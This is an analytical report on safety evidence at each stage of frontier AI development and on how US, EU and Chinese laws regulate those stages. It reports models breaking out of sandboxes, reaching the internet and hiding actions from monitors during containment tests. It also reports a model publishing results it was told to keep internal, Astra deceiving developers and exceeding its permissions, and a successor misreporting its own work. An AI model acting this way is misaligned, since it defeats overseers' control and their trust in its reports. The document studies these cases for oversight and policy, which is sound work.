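A reviewer at an early gate sees mainly evidence about the computers, network and staff around the model, because most evidence about how the model behaves appears only after it has been trained and used. Whether the early evidence is enough depends on what the developer is trying to argue.

Clymer and colleagues divide arguments for a model's safety into four types, which they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond:

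- **Inability:** the robber is an infant. The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The model might be dangerous if it were free, but the developer's restrictions hold it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber does not steal. The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- **Deference:** the head of the security company says the diamond is safe. An AI adviser with good judgement vouches for the model.

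They expected developers to move down this list as models became more capable. In 2024 they could still write that AI systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing the worst outcomes. The break-ins of 2026 make that claim hard to defend for hacking. But a developer can use a different argument for each danger, and might still show that a model good at hacking would be little help in making a pathogen.

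### Before pretraining

Before a pretraining run, a developer can forecast one property of the model well: its loss, the average error in its predictions of the next piece of text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation. Researchers call this relationship a scaling law, and a common version is:

*L*(*C*) = *c* + *a* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>

Here *L* is the loss and *C* is the computation. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used, because text is never fully predictable. Engineers find *a*, *b* and *c* by fitting the curve to smaller runs.

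In an invented example, *c* is 1.7 and every hundredfold increase in computation halves the rest of the loss, which makes *b* about 0.15. The company has finished three runs and is planning a fourth:

| Computation (operations) | Loss above the floor of 1.7 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> (planned) | 0.2 | 1.9 (forecast) |

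The three finished runs together took about 1 per cent of the computation that the fourth will need, so the forecast is cheap.

OpenAI made a forecast of this kind for GPT-4. In its March 2023 technical report, the company said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth. But OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were hard to predict. On one reasoning test, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

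Later research has kept this distinction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on what happens inside models, says that total loss is predictable before training, but that such forecasts fail for individual abilities because of sudden changes during training.

One reason is that loss is an average over an enormous amount of text. Very little of that text concerns flaws in browser software, so a model could become much better at finding such flaws while its loss hardly changed.

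Another reason is that dangerous tasks usually have many steps. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time completes the attack less than once in a thousand attempts, so testers will probably never see it happen. At 90 per cent per step, the model succeeds about one time in eight, and at 97 per cent more than half the time. The model's success rate per step rose steadily, but anyone who measured only completed attacks would have seen almost nothing and then a sudden jump.

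Developers can reduce this problem by testing models on parts of a dangerous task and on easier versions of it, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. The results show how far a model is from the full ability, a distance they call a margin of safety. A developer with such results for several earlier models could make a rough forecast for the next one. This would support an inability argument before training only if the margin were wide, because the forecast could easily be wrong by more than a narrow margin.

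In late 2026 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies should have to show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would define the levels by perplexity combined with other evaluations. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, which developers can forecast. If the loss is 1.9, the perplexity is *e*<sup>1.9</sup>, or about 6.7, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between six or seven equally likely continuations.

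This would give a regulator a number before the run begins, but it has serious weaknesses. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Those improvements come largely from reinforcement learning, the phase that produced the models in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its past models, but outsiders can't check the figures because OpenAI calculated them on its own internal code.

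*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper range of scores that models with a given amount of computation achieve, instead of a typical score. According to the paper, scores on ordinary tests often follow simple curves as computation increases under controlled conditions, but models trained with similar computation can differ widely after the later phases of training, which bring out abilities that pretraining left hidden. The upper range may be more useful to regulators because safeguards have to work on the most capable model the company might end up with.

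### Before an RL run

At the start of an RL run, reviewers have a model they can test, and they may have data from earlier runs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the most thorough public attempt to forecast how such a run will go. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). They describe the model's pass rate, *R*, with a curve that starts slowly, rises and then levels off:

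*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the pass rate at the start and *A* is the ceiling. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model with a starting pass rate of 20 per cent, a ceiling of 60 per cent, a *C*<sub>mid</sub> of 10,000 GPU-hours and a *B* of 1 reaches 40 per cent after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50 per cent after 30,000 and 56 per cent after 90,000.

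In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The model's results followed the extended curve closely. With a larger model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted results up to 45,000.

This is an advance, but a reviewer could not have used it before the run, because the forecast needs early results from the run itself. It is better suited to approval in stages. The forecast also holds only for a fixed method. In one case, changing the precision of the arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Methods that looked better in small runs sometimes did worse in large ones. An approval based on such a forecast should therefore lapse if engineers change the method.

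The curve also describes only the skill the run is training. Khatri and colleagues measured it on 1,000 maths problems held out from the training set. A regulator would worry more about a skill nobody meant to train, such as getting round a sandbox, and there may be no score for that skill to extrapolate from.

A second set of experiments suggests more caution even about the trained skill. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to results from RL runs, one that keeps rising at a steady rate and one that levels off. Both fitted the available results well but gave different forecasts beyond them, and the more accurate curve varied between runs and between tests. A reviewer halfway through a run could not have used these curves to tell whether the model was close to its ceiling.

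Researchers have also tried to predict when an ability will appear by watching for something simpler that it depends on. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied when public language models with 70 to 410 million parameters became able to continue a sequence they had already seen once. A simpler component, which keeps track of the previous word, appeared a stage earlier in the saved checkpoints. An inspector could treat a precursor like this as a signal to pause the run and test the model.

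These models are thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, though, and the method works only if researchers already know the precursor. A precursor to copying a sequence is probably far easier to find than a precursor to deceiving a monitor. The smallest model also lost much of its new ability later in training, so a result at one checkpoint may not hold at the next.

### What a reviewer can learn from the facility

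The training cluster exists before the run, so a reviewer can attack it. OpenAI's work in the autumn of 2026 is the best public example of what such attacks can reveal.

OpenAI now surrounds a model in training with three kinds of barrier. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company set its strongest models to attack these barriers and that they succeeded several times. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the models exploited unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had configured its own services. They broke out of their sandboxes, got from one system into another and connected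 to the internet. They could also pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI says it made the necessary fixes before it resumed RL training on 1 October.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's programmers had corrected the fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version at the time. A reviewer who compared OpenAI's software with a list of known vulnerabilities would have missed the flaw, and only an actual attack was likely to reveal it.

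The attacks also tested the monitoring. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than saying no such route exists. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since repaired every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times. A regulator could make that verification a condition of approval.

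Staffing is easier to check than software. A reviewer can ask who is on call overnight and run a drill by triggering an alert without warning. After the September escape, this drill should obviously be required.

All this evidence supports a control argument. In Clymer and colleagues' version, the developer assumes that the model will pursue its best available strategy for causing harm, and hires a red team to find that strategy first. Because the argument assumes the worst about the model's goals, a reviewer can assess it before the model exists. Clymer and colleagues think a control argument can be very strong if the margin is wide, but they warn that a sufficiently capable model might find an escape plan that the red team missed.

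That warning applies especially before training, because the attackers in OpenAI's tests were existing models and the containment has to hold the next one. A developer can partly compensate by giving the attackers advantages that a model in training would not have, such as network diagrams, source code and more time.

### The run that OpenAI held back in August

In August 2026, OpenAI delayed its largest planned frontier RL run to gather evidence. The delay shows what evidence a developer can produce before such a run and how much of it outsiders can see.

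The delay followed the warning in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused for two weeks the RL training of models meant for release, and that the large run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, though the incident had made them more urgent.

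OpenAI said it would carry out smaller training runs and evaluations in the meantime to assess how the model behaved, check that its safeguards worked, and gather more evidence of alignment. Engineers can use a short run on the same tasks to test whether the rewards encourage cheating, by counting forbidden attempts and seeing whether the number rises. They can also check whether alerts go off and staff respond. But a short run is weaker evidence of alignment, since a less capable model may behave well only because it hasn't found a way to misbehave.

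Before the restart, OpenAI published its new requirements. They included stronger sandboxes for any code written by a model, a network in which an attacker who took over one service could not use it to reach the internet, and constant simulated attacks. OpenAI also added detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. But the 18 August post did not set a result that the smaller runs had to achieve before the large run could go ahead.

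OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August and announced this on 1 September. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. The announcement covered Astra's tests at length but gave no results from the smaller runs. Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI waited and roughly what it built meanwhile, but not what it learned about the model's behaviour.

The September escape came twenty-three days after the restart. The new requirements had not prevented it, whether or not it involved the same run. An outside reviewer with a veto might not have prevented it either, but could have asked for the results of the smaller runs and a written standard for judging them.

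### Before internal deployment

After the main training, evaluators can test the model itself, which gives far more specific results than any forecast. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them. Astra scored 100 per cent on a standard test of attacks on known flaws. That test could not show how much further the model's ability went, and OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and combined them into complete attacks. By 1 September, the assessment had changed from "cannot rule out" to a definite finding that Astra met the Critical threshold.

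It is harder to show that a model *lacks* an ability. Clymer and colleagues explain that testers usually use proxy tasks, which are safer tasks a model would have to manage before it could do the dangerous one. For example, they might ask basic questions about weapons development instead of requesting a weapon. If the model fails, they train it on human demonstrations of the task and test it again, in case it needed only a little help or was deliberately underperforming. A model that still fails probably lacks the ability. But the method assumes that the training would have brought out any hidden ability, and Clymer and colleagues say researchers don't yet understand when that is true.

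Alignment tests ask what a model chooses to do, and their results depend heavily on the situation. Two tests of the same two models gave opposite rankings:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the model tries to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard hacking task | 56% of tests | None |
| UK AI Security Institute: the model completes an unauthorised attack on simulated software suppliers | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |

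OpenAI designed its test around the Hugging Face incident. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in the institute's simulations, Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers, and it attacked targets even after evaluators told it that anything not listed was off limits. Neither test used the standard safeguards that customers would have.

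The two results can be partly reconciled. OpenAI counted attempts, while the institute counted completed attacks, so Astra's higher figure in the institute's results may partly reflect greater skill. OpenAI had also concentrated on teaching Astra to respect security restrictions, which may have helped more in situations that resembled its training. A reviewer who saw only OpenAI's test would have concluded that Astra was much safer than Sol, which is a good reason to require tests from more than one organisation.

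The institute added that Astra's awareness of the simulation might have influenced its behaviour. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem for every alignment test. Test environments often contain clues, such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or an easily found opportunity to misbehave.

A model that can recognise tests may seem to misbehave less often than it really does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of situations that it believes are real and never when it believes it is in a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will see misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of them, a tenth of the true rate. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, because a model that recognises a simulation may treat an attack as a harmless exercise and do something it would avoid in real life. The institute found that Astra sometimes recognised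 that an action was outside its permitted scope and went ahead because it considered the action harmless.

A model's awareness that it is being tested also makes improvements hard to interpret. Feakins and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Apollo Research used a training method to reduce a measure of scheming, meaning covert behaviour against a developer's wishes, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. If that training also made the model better at spotting tests, some of the apparent improvement would disappear in real use.

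Testers can build more realistic environments from records of real work. They can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test and report those cases separately. OpenAI's training guidelines call for worst-case stress tests, as thezvi notes. None of these measures proves that a model that behaved well believed the situation was real.

For this reason, a trustworthiness argument is still weak at this gate. Clymer and colleagues think developers will probably need fundamental research advances before they can show that a model isn't waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. Until then, a developer who wants permission for internal use has to rely mainly on control.

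Control arguments increasingly involve some deference to AI systems as well. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If one model monitors another, the reviewer also needs evidence that the monitor is reliable. Clymer and colleagues likewise argue that a "watchdog" model needs its own trustworthiness argument to show it is reliable. In 2024 they thought AI systems were far from credible enough for important safety decisions. Models have improved a great deal since, but a developer who asks a reviewer to accept an AI system's verdict still has to show why that system is honest.

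### Before public release

Before release, a reviewer can ask for records of how the company's staff have used the model, including alarms, complaints and failed attempts to get round restrictions. These records cover real work, so they are less vulnerable than tests to evaluation awareness.

In July 2026 OpenAI described the behaviour of a long-running model that it had temporarily withdrawn from its staff. While a small group used the model under monitoring, it kept looking for ways round its restrictions where earlier models had given up. In one case, OpenAI had told it to share its results only inside the company, but it spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published them on a public website. In another, it got round a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. Each action could look acceptable on its own, so safeguards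 that approved or blocked single actions missed the overall pattern.

OpenAI had missed these failures in testing partly because it had designed its tests for shorter tasks. It also found that the model tended to forget its instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them. A new monitor examines the whole course of a task and can pause it.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It reported no serious breach in the weeks after it restored limited access. This evidence is useful but fairly thin. The replays did not always produce the same behaviour, OpenAI judged severity itself, and a monitor may do well on past incidents because engineers built it with them in mind.

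GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026, is a different case because tests before release showed that it gave misleading accounts of its own work and tended to exceed its permissions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at avoiding "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance the persistence that users want with respect for limits. Training a model to keep working when it meets obstacles may also make it more likely to bypass restrictions.

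On 1 September, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. Within a month it scrapped the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for being less aligned. Good results for one model are therefore weak evidence about the next, even when the two are closely related. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause and use further RL to reward the right behaviour. A reviewer of that RL run should ask whether OpenAI has found the cause.

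*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports Jain as saying that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. A lower bar for internal use might be reasonable if staff use the model under close monitoring. But a model that misreports its own actions could do a lot of damage in a company's research, so the company needs to justify the lower bar separately.

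Records of internal use also cover too few tasks to rule out rare incidents. If staff give a model 300,000 tasks and nobody records a serious incident, the true rate is probably below one in 100,000. But if customers then give the model 50 million tasks a day, a rate of one in 100,000 would mean 500 serious incidents daily. Customers will also set different tasks from staff, and some will be trying to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues distinguish this change of setting from "black swans", inputs so rare that testers never meet them but common enough to appear in wide use. The records also contain only what the monitor caught or somebody reported.

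Outside assessors are starting to examine evidence of this kind. Under the agreement thezvi describes, Apollo Research will check whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their safeguards during internal use, and whether demanding tests can provoke them to try. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

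### Whether a stage has to be allowed before anyone can judge it

OpenAI concludes from the long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that companies therefore have to deploy a model in a limited way to learn about it. If this is true without qualification, gates have a serious problem, because a reviewer would need evidence from internal use to approve internal use, and evidence from public use to approve release.

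The conclusion is partly right. Nobody had thought to test for the long-running model's failures until it committed them. But OpenAI needed only a small, monitored group of users to find them. A reviewer can usually ask for the smallest step that would answer a particular question, and approve that step alone:

| Question | Smallest step that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Can the cluster contain a capable model? | Attacks on it by an existing model, before the run starts |
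| Do the training tasks reward cheating? | A short run on those tasks |
| Can the model find unknown software flaws? | Tests of a checkpoint in a sealed environment |
| Does it follow instructions through days of work? | Use by a few staff, with monitoring and few permissions |
| Do the safeguards stop hostile users? | Attacks on the finished product by hired specialists |
| What goes wrong at very large scale? | Release to gradually larger groups of customers |

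Only the last question clearly requires public use to answer. The first can be answered without a new model, so a reviewer has the least excuse for skipping it.

Small steps work only when a failure is visible and the developer can reverse its decision. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it can't use a trial publication to gather evidence. Secret sabotage of research might not be visible during a trial, because a model could alter a dataset and nobody would notice until much later. The long-running model's small trial was not entirely harmless either. OpenAI quickly closed the model's public posting, but other people had already seen it and built on it. The posting contained a useful research result, but it could have contained confidential data.

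A developer can also misuse the argument that it has to deploy to learn, since there is always more to learn from wider use. A reviewer should therefore ask what the developer expects to find out, how it will recognise a bad result and what it will do in response, because without those answers the trial is no different from a launch.

### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think most writing on AI safety cases starts too late. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and update it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly write theirs at the end, to justify deployment. The York researchers compare this with aviation, where an aircraft's safety depends on careful engineering decisions throughout development, not only on test flights before sale.

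Feakins and colleagues at York direct part of this criticism at Clymer and colleagues, who concentrate on deployment decisions. The York researchers want a safety case to include earlier choices, such as whether the developer removed information about dangerous weapons from the pretraining data. It might also include a decision not to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues also reject Clymer and colleagues' proposal for a rival "risk case". They say that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the people who devised risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them.

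They also object to splitting a safety case into parts such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. This could be an argument against having several gates. If a developer wrote three unconnected documents for three reviewers, each reviewer might assume that another had dealt with a problem. For example, the first could accept a risky training method because they expected monitoring to catch any bad behaviour, and the second could accept weak monitoring because the first had approved the training.

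A regulator with several gates can still require a single safety case, which the developer extends at each gate, much as a reactor company expands its preliminary safety report into the final one. The York researchers recommend a hazard log, a running list of every known danger and the action taken against it. Somebody also has to take responsibility for the remaining risks. A reviewer before public release could use the log to see what the developer promised before training and whether it kept those promises.

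Feakins and colleagues' comparison with aircraft is more convincing as a criticism than as a remedy. An aircraft engineer can calculate how much stronger a thicker part will make a wing, but an AI developer who changes the training data or rewards can rarely say how much less deceptive the model will be. They accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for systems this uncertain. A complete record of careful decisions might therefore give a reviewer less assurance about an AI model than it would about an aircraft.

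A record of each change to the tasks, graders and data, along with the effect engineers expected, would help when something went wrong. For example, OpenAI has to work out why GPT-6.1 Astra became less honest than its predecessor. If its engineers kept such a record, they can start from a list of possible causes. The reviewer of the next RL run could then check the same list before allowing the run to go ahead.

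## How laws define the stages and what they require at each

None of the main frontier AI laws in the United States, the European Union or China requires a developer to get permission before it trains a model or lets its staff use one. Only China's rules let officials hold back a model's public release. The other laws rely on reports, audits and fines.

Three American states have passed broad laws on frontier models, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as variations on one template. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, largely regardless of where the developer is based. The federal government's testing scheme is voluntary.

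### What each law requires

| Rules | Before training | Before internal deployment | At public release | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Nothing to file for the run, but a published framework must cover the security of unreleased weights | The framework must describe the company's own review; confidential summaries go to the state about every three months | A public report that summarises the risk assessments | Nobody |
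| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | The company files its identity and ownership | As in California, on a schedule the state accepts | As in California | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315, in force from January 2027 | As in New York | As in California, with a yearly audit from 2028 | As in California, with the same audit | Nobody |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody; these laws concern auditors |
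| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Notice to the European Commission once the developer knows the model will pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Largely exempt under the Act; the developer's own risk assessment under the voluntary code | Documentation and risk assessment; under the code, a report to regulators | Nobody in advance, though the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later |
| China's filing rules | Nothing for the run itself | Exempt | A security assessment and a filing | The internet regulator, in practice |

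California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two). SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols "before initiating training", according to a California State Assembly (2025) analysis, but SB 53 has no such requirement (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). Most of SB 53's duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

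These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they review risks and safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally". They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Staff could start using a model in January and the state might not learn of it until March. Late amendments to the bill made the summaries confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

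The Attorney General can seek that penalty when a company breaks its own framework, so the conditions a company sets for each stage have some legal force. For example, if the framework requires certain safeguards before internal use, using the model internally without them is a violation. The company can change the framework, but it must publish the change and explain it within 30 days.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a replacement text in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The new text (New York State Senate, 2026) copies most of California's definitions. It also says no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a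 year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million. The office in charge may add reporting requirements by regulation, so it might eventually ask for safety evidence before training, but the Act gives it no power to reject that evidence.

Illinois has a similar filing requirement, but its main addition is an independent safety audit. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines internal controls and reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and reports. The company must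 publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. A company could pass the audit by fully following a weak framework.

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how it will recognise competent auditors, which the law calls independent verification organisations. It expressly creates no duty to use one before developing or deploying a model, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary. A company that has an audit can cite it if sued over harm from the model, though the audit doesn't settle the case. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the second law, AB 1405, as enacted on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. An earlier version,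 described in a California State Assembly analysis, covered only audits that another state law already required.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the earliest notice about a particular model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it. A company that plans a larger training run may therefore have to give notice very early, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply.

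The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. Its preamble says a model used purely for internal processes should not count as on the market, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, covers more of this period. Developers who sign it agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, and to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, but since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers, and it can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

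In China, interim measures in force since August 2023 apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public, and exempt those that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company has to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, the company waits for officials to accept the filing before it launches. The national standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample. Most of the risks it lists concern content, such as political material and discrimination, so a model could pass without anyone measuring how well it can hack.

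### Which incidents the states would hear about

The American laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Under their definition, theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model counts if the model used it to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

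The September escape from OpenAI's training network injured nobody, so under these definitions the company would probably have had to report it only if the model had deceived OpenAI in that way. The Hugging Face break-in comes closer to meeting them, because the models sometimes tried to alter records. Even if a company reports an incident, the state forms have an entry for internal use but none for training or testing, where most of the break-ins of 2026 happened.

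### When training begins and which runs count

A law that required review "before training" would have to define when training starts. A company might begin with small runs to fit a scaling curve, then move to pretraining, and begin reinforcement learning months later. Under the California and New York laws, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a model for which it has used, or intends to use, enough computation, but neither law defines "initiated".

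The reference to intention is useful because it can cover a run before it reaches the threshold. Suppose a run will use 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a steady rate over 100 days. It passes 10<sup>26</sup> on day 20, so a rule that counted only computation already done would miss the first 20 days. Illinois left out the words about intention, which gives a company on day 10 some room to argue that it isn't covered yet. Even with those words, a company could plan a run of 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, like the results and keep going. It would be covered once it passed the threshold, too late for a review before training.

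The simplest workable definition of the start of training is probably the first step of any run whose budget exceeds the threshold. Frontier developers have to reserve large numbers of chips in advance, so a budget exists and an inspector can ask to see it. The European notice requirement also relies on this advance planning.

All three state laws add the computation from any later fine-tuning, RL or other material changes to that of the original training. A base model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations therefore becomes a frontier model after an RL run of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Once a model has passed the threshold, a further RL run does not by itself trigger a new requirement. The company has to publish a new report only when it deploys a "substantially modified version", which the company defines in its own framework.

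The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If OpenAI put GPT-6.1 Astra, which it scrapped for deception, through more reinforcement learning and then released it, the guidelines would still count it as the same model. OpenAI would have to keep its risk assessment up to date, but a rule that required one approval per model would not require a second approval.

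An earlier Californian bill defined "post-training modification" more widely. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the term covered fine-tuning, giving a model access to tools or data, and removing its safeguards. A review requirement based on that definition might have applied to the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for it. It would also apply whenever an engineer connected a model to a new database, which could happen several times a day.

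Coverage also depends on whose computation counts. Suppose a small company downloads a model that somebody else trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars. The model is over the threshold, but California and New York define a frontier developer by the computation that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the small company is not covered. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, which is far more than it takes to remove a model's refusals.

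### What a computation threshold misses

Europe's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> and the American states' is 10<sup>26</sup>, so the developers of many models have duties in Europe but none in those states. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator that could review five models thoroughly could not do the same for 200, most of which would no longer be near the frontier.

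The state laws include RL in the total, but they don't explain how to count it. Suppose a base model took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and an RL run adds 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, with four-fifths of those used to generate and grade attempts and the rest to adjust the weights. If everything counts, the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, above the threshold. If only the adjustments count, it is 7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, below it. Regulators could settle this with a sentence of guidance, and they should count everything, because the model learns what works from the attempts. The preamble to the EU Act already counts the computation used to generate artificial training data.

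Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one, is harder to regulate. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger model's ability at a small fraction of the cost. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version of New York's law applied to models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. The amended law has no such clause, and neither do the laws in California and Illinois. A company could therefore keep a large model for its own use and sell only the distilled version, without publishing the report that the large model would need.

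Extra computation at the moment of use also escapes the total, as in the case of OpenAI's o1-mini.

By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in the state's law, including that of a frontier model. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are also good criteria for judging a definition of any stage.

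### Research, internal use and partner access

The phrase "use it extensively internally" in California's law could refer to the number of staff, the number of tasks or the importance of the work. The law lets each company choose the measure in its framework. Twenty researchers running a million agents may therefore qualify as extensive use at a company that counts tasks but not at one that counts users.

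An AI company could easily stretch an exemption for research, because research is its ordinary business. The exemption could depend on the distinction in annawang's proposal between studying a model and using it as a tool. Engineers who give a checkpoint 10,000 coding problems to see how many it solves are studying it, but if they let it merge code into the company's systems, they are using it, even if the code belongs to a research project. An auditor could fairly easily check which they are doing by looking at what the model has permission to change.

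A limited trial on real work, such as OpenAI's with its long-running model, fits both sides of this distinction. A regulator could allow such a trial if it had a fixed number of users, a list of permissions and an end date.

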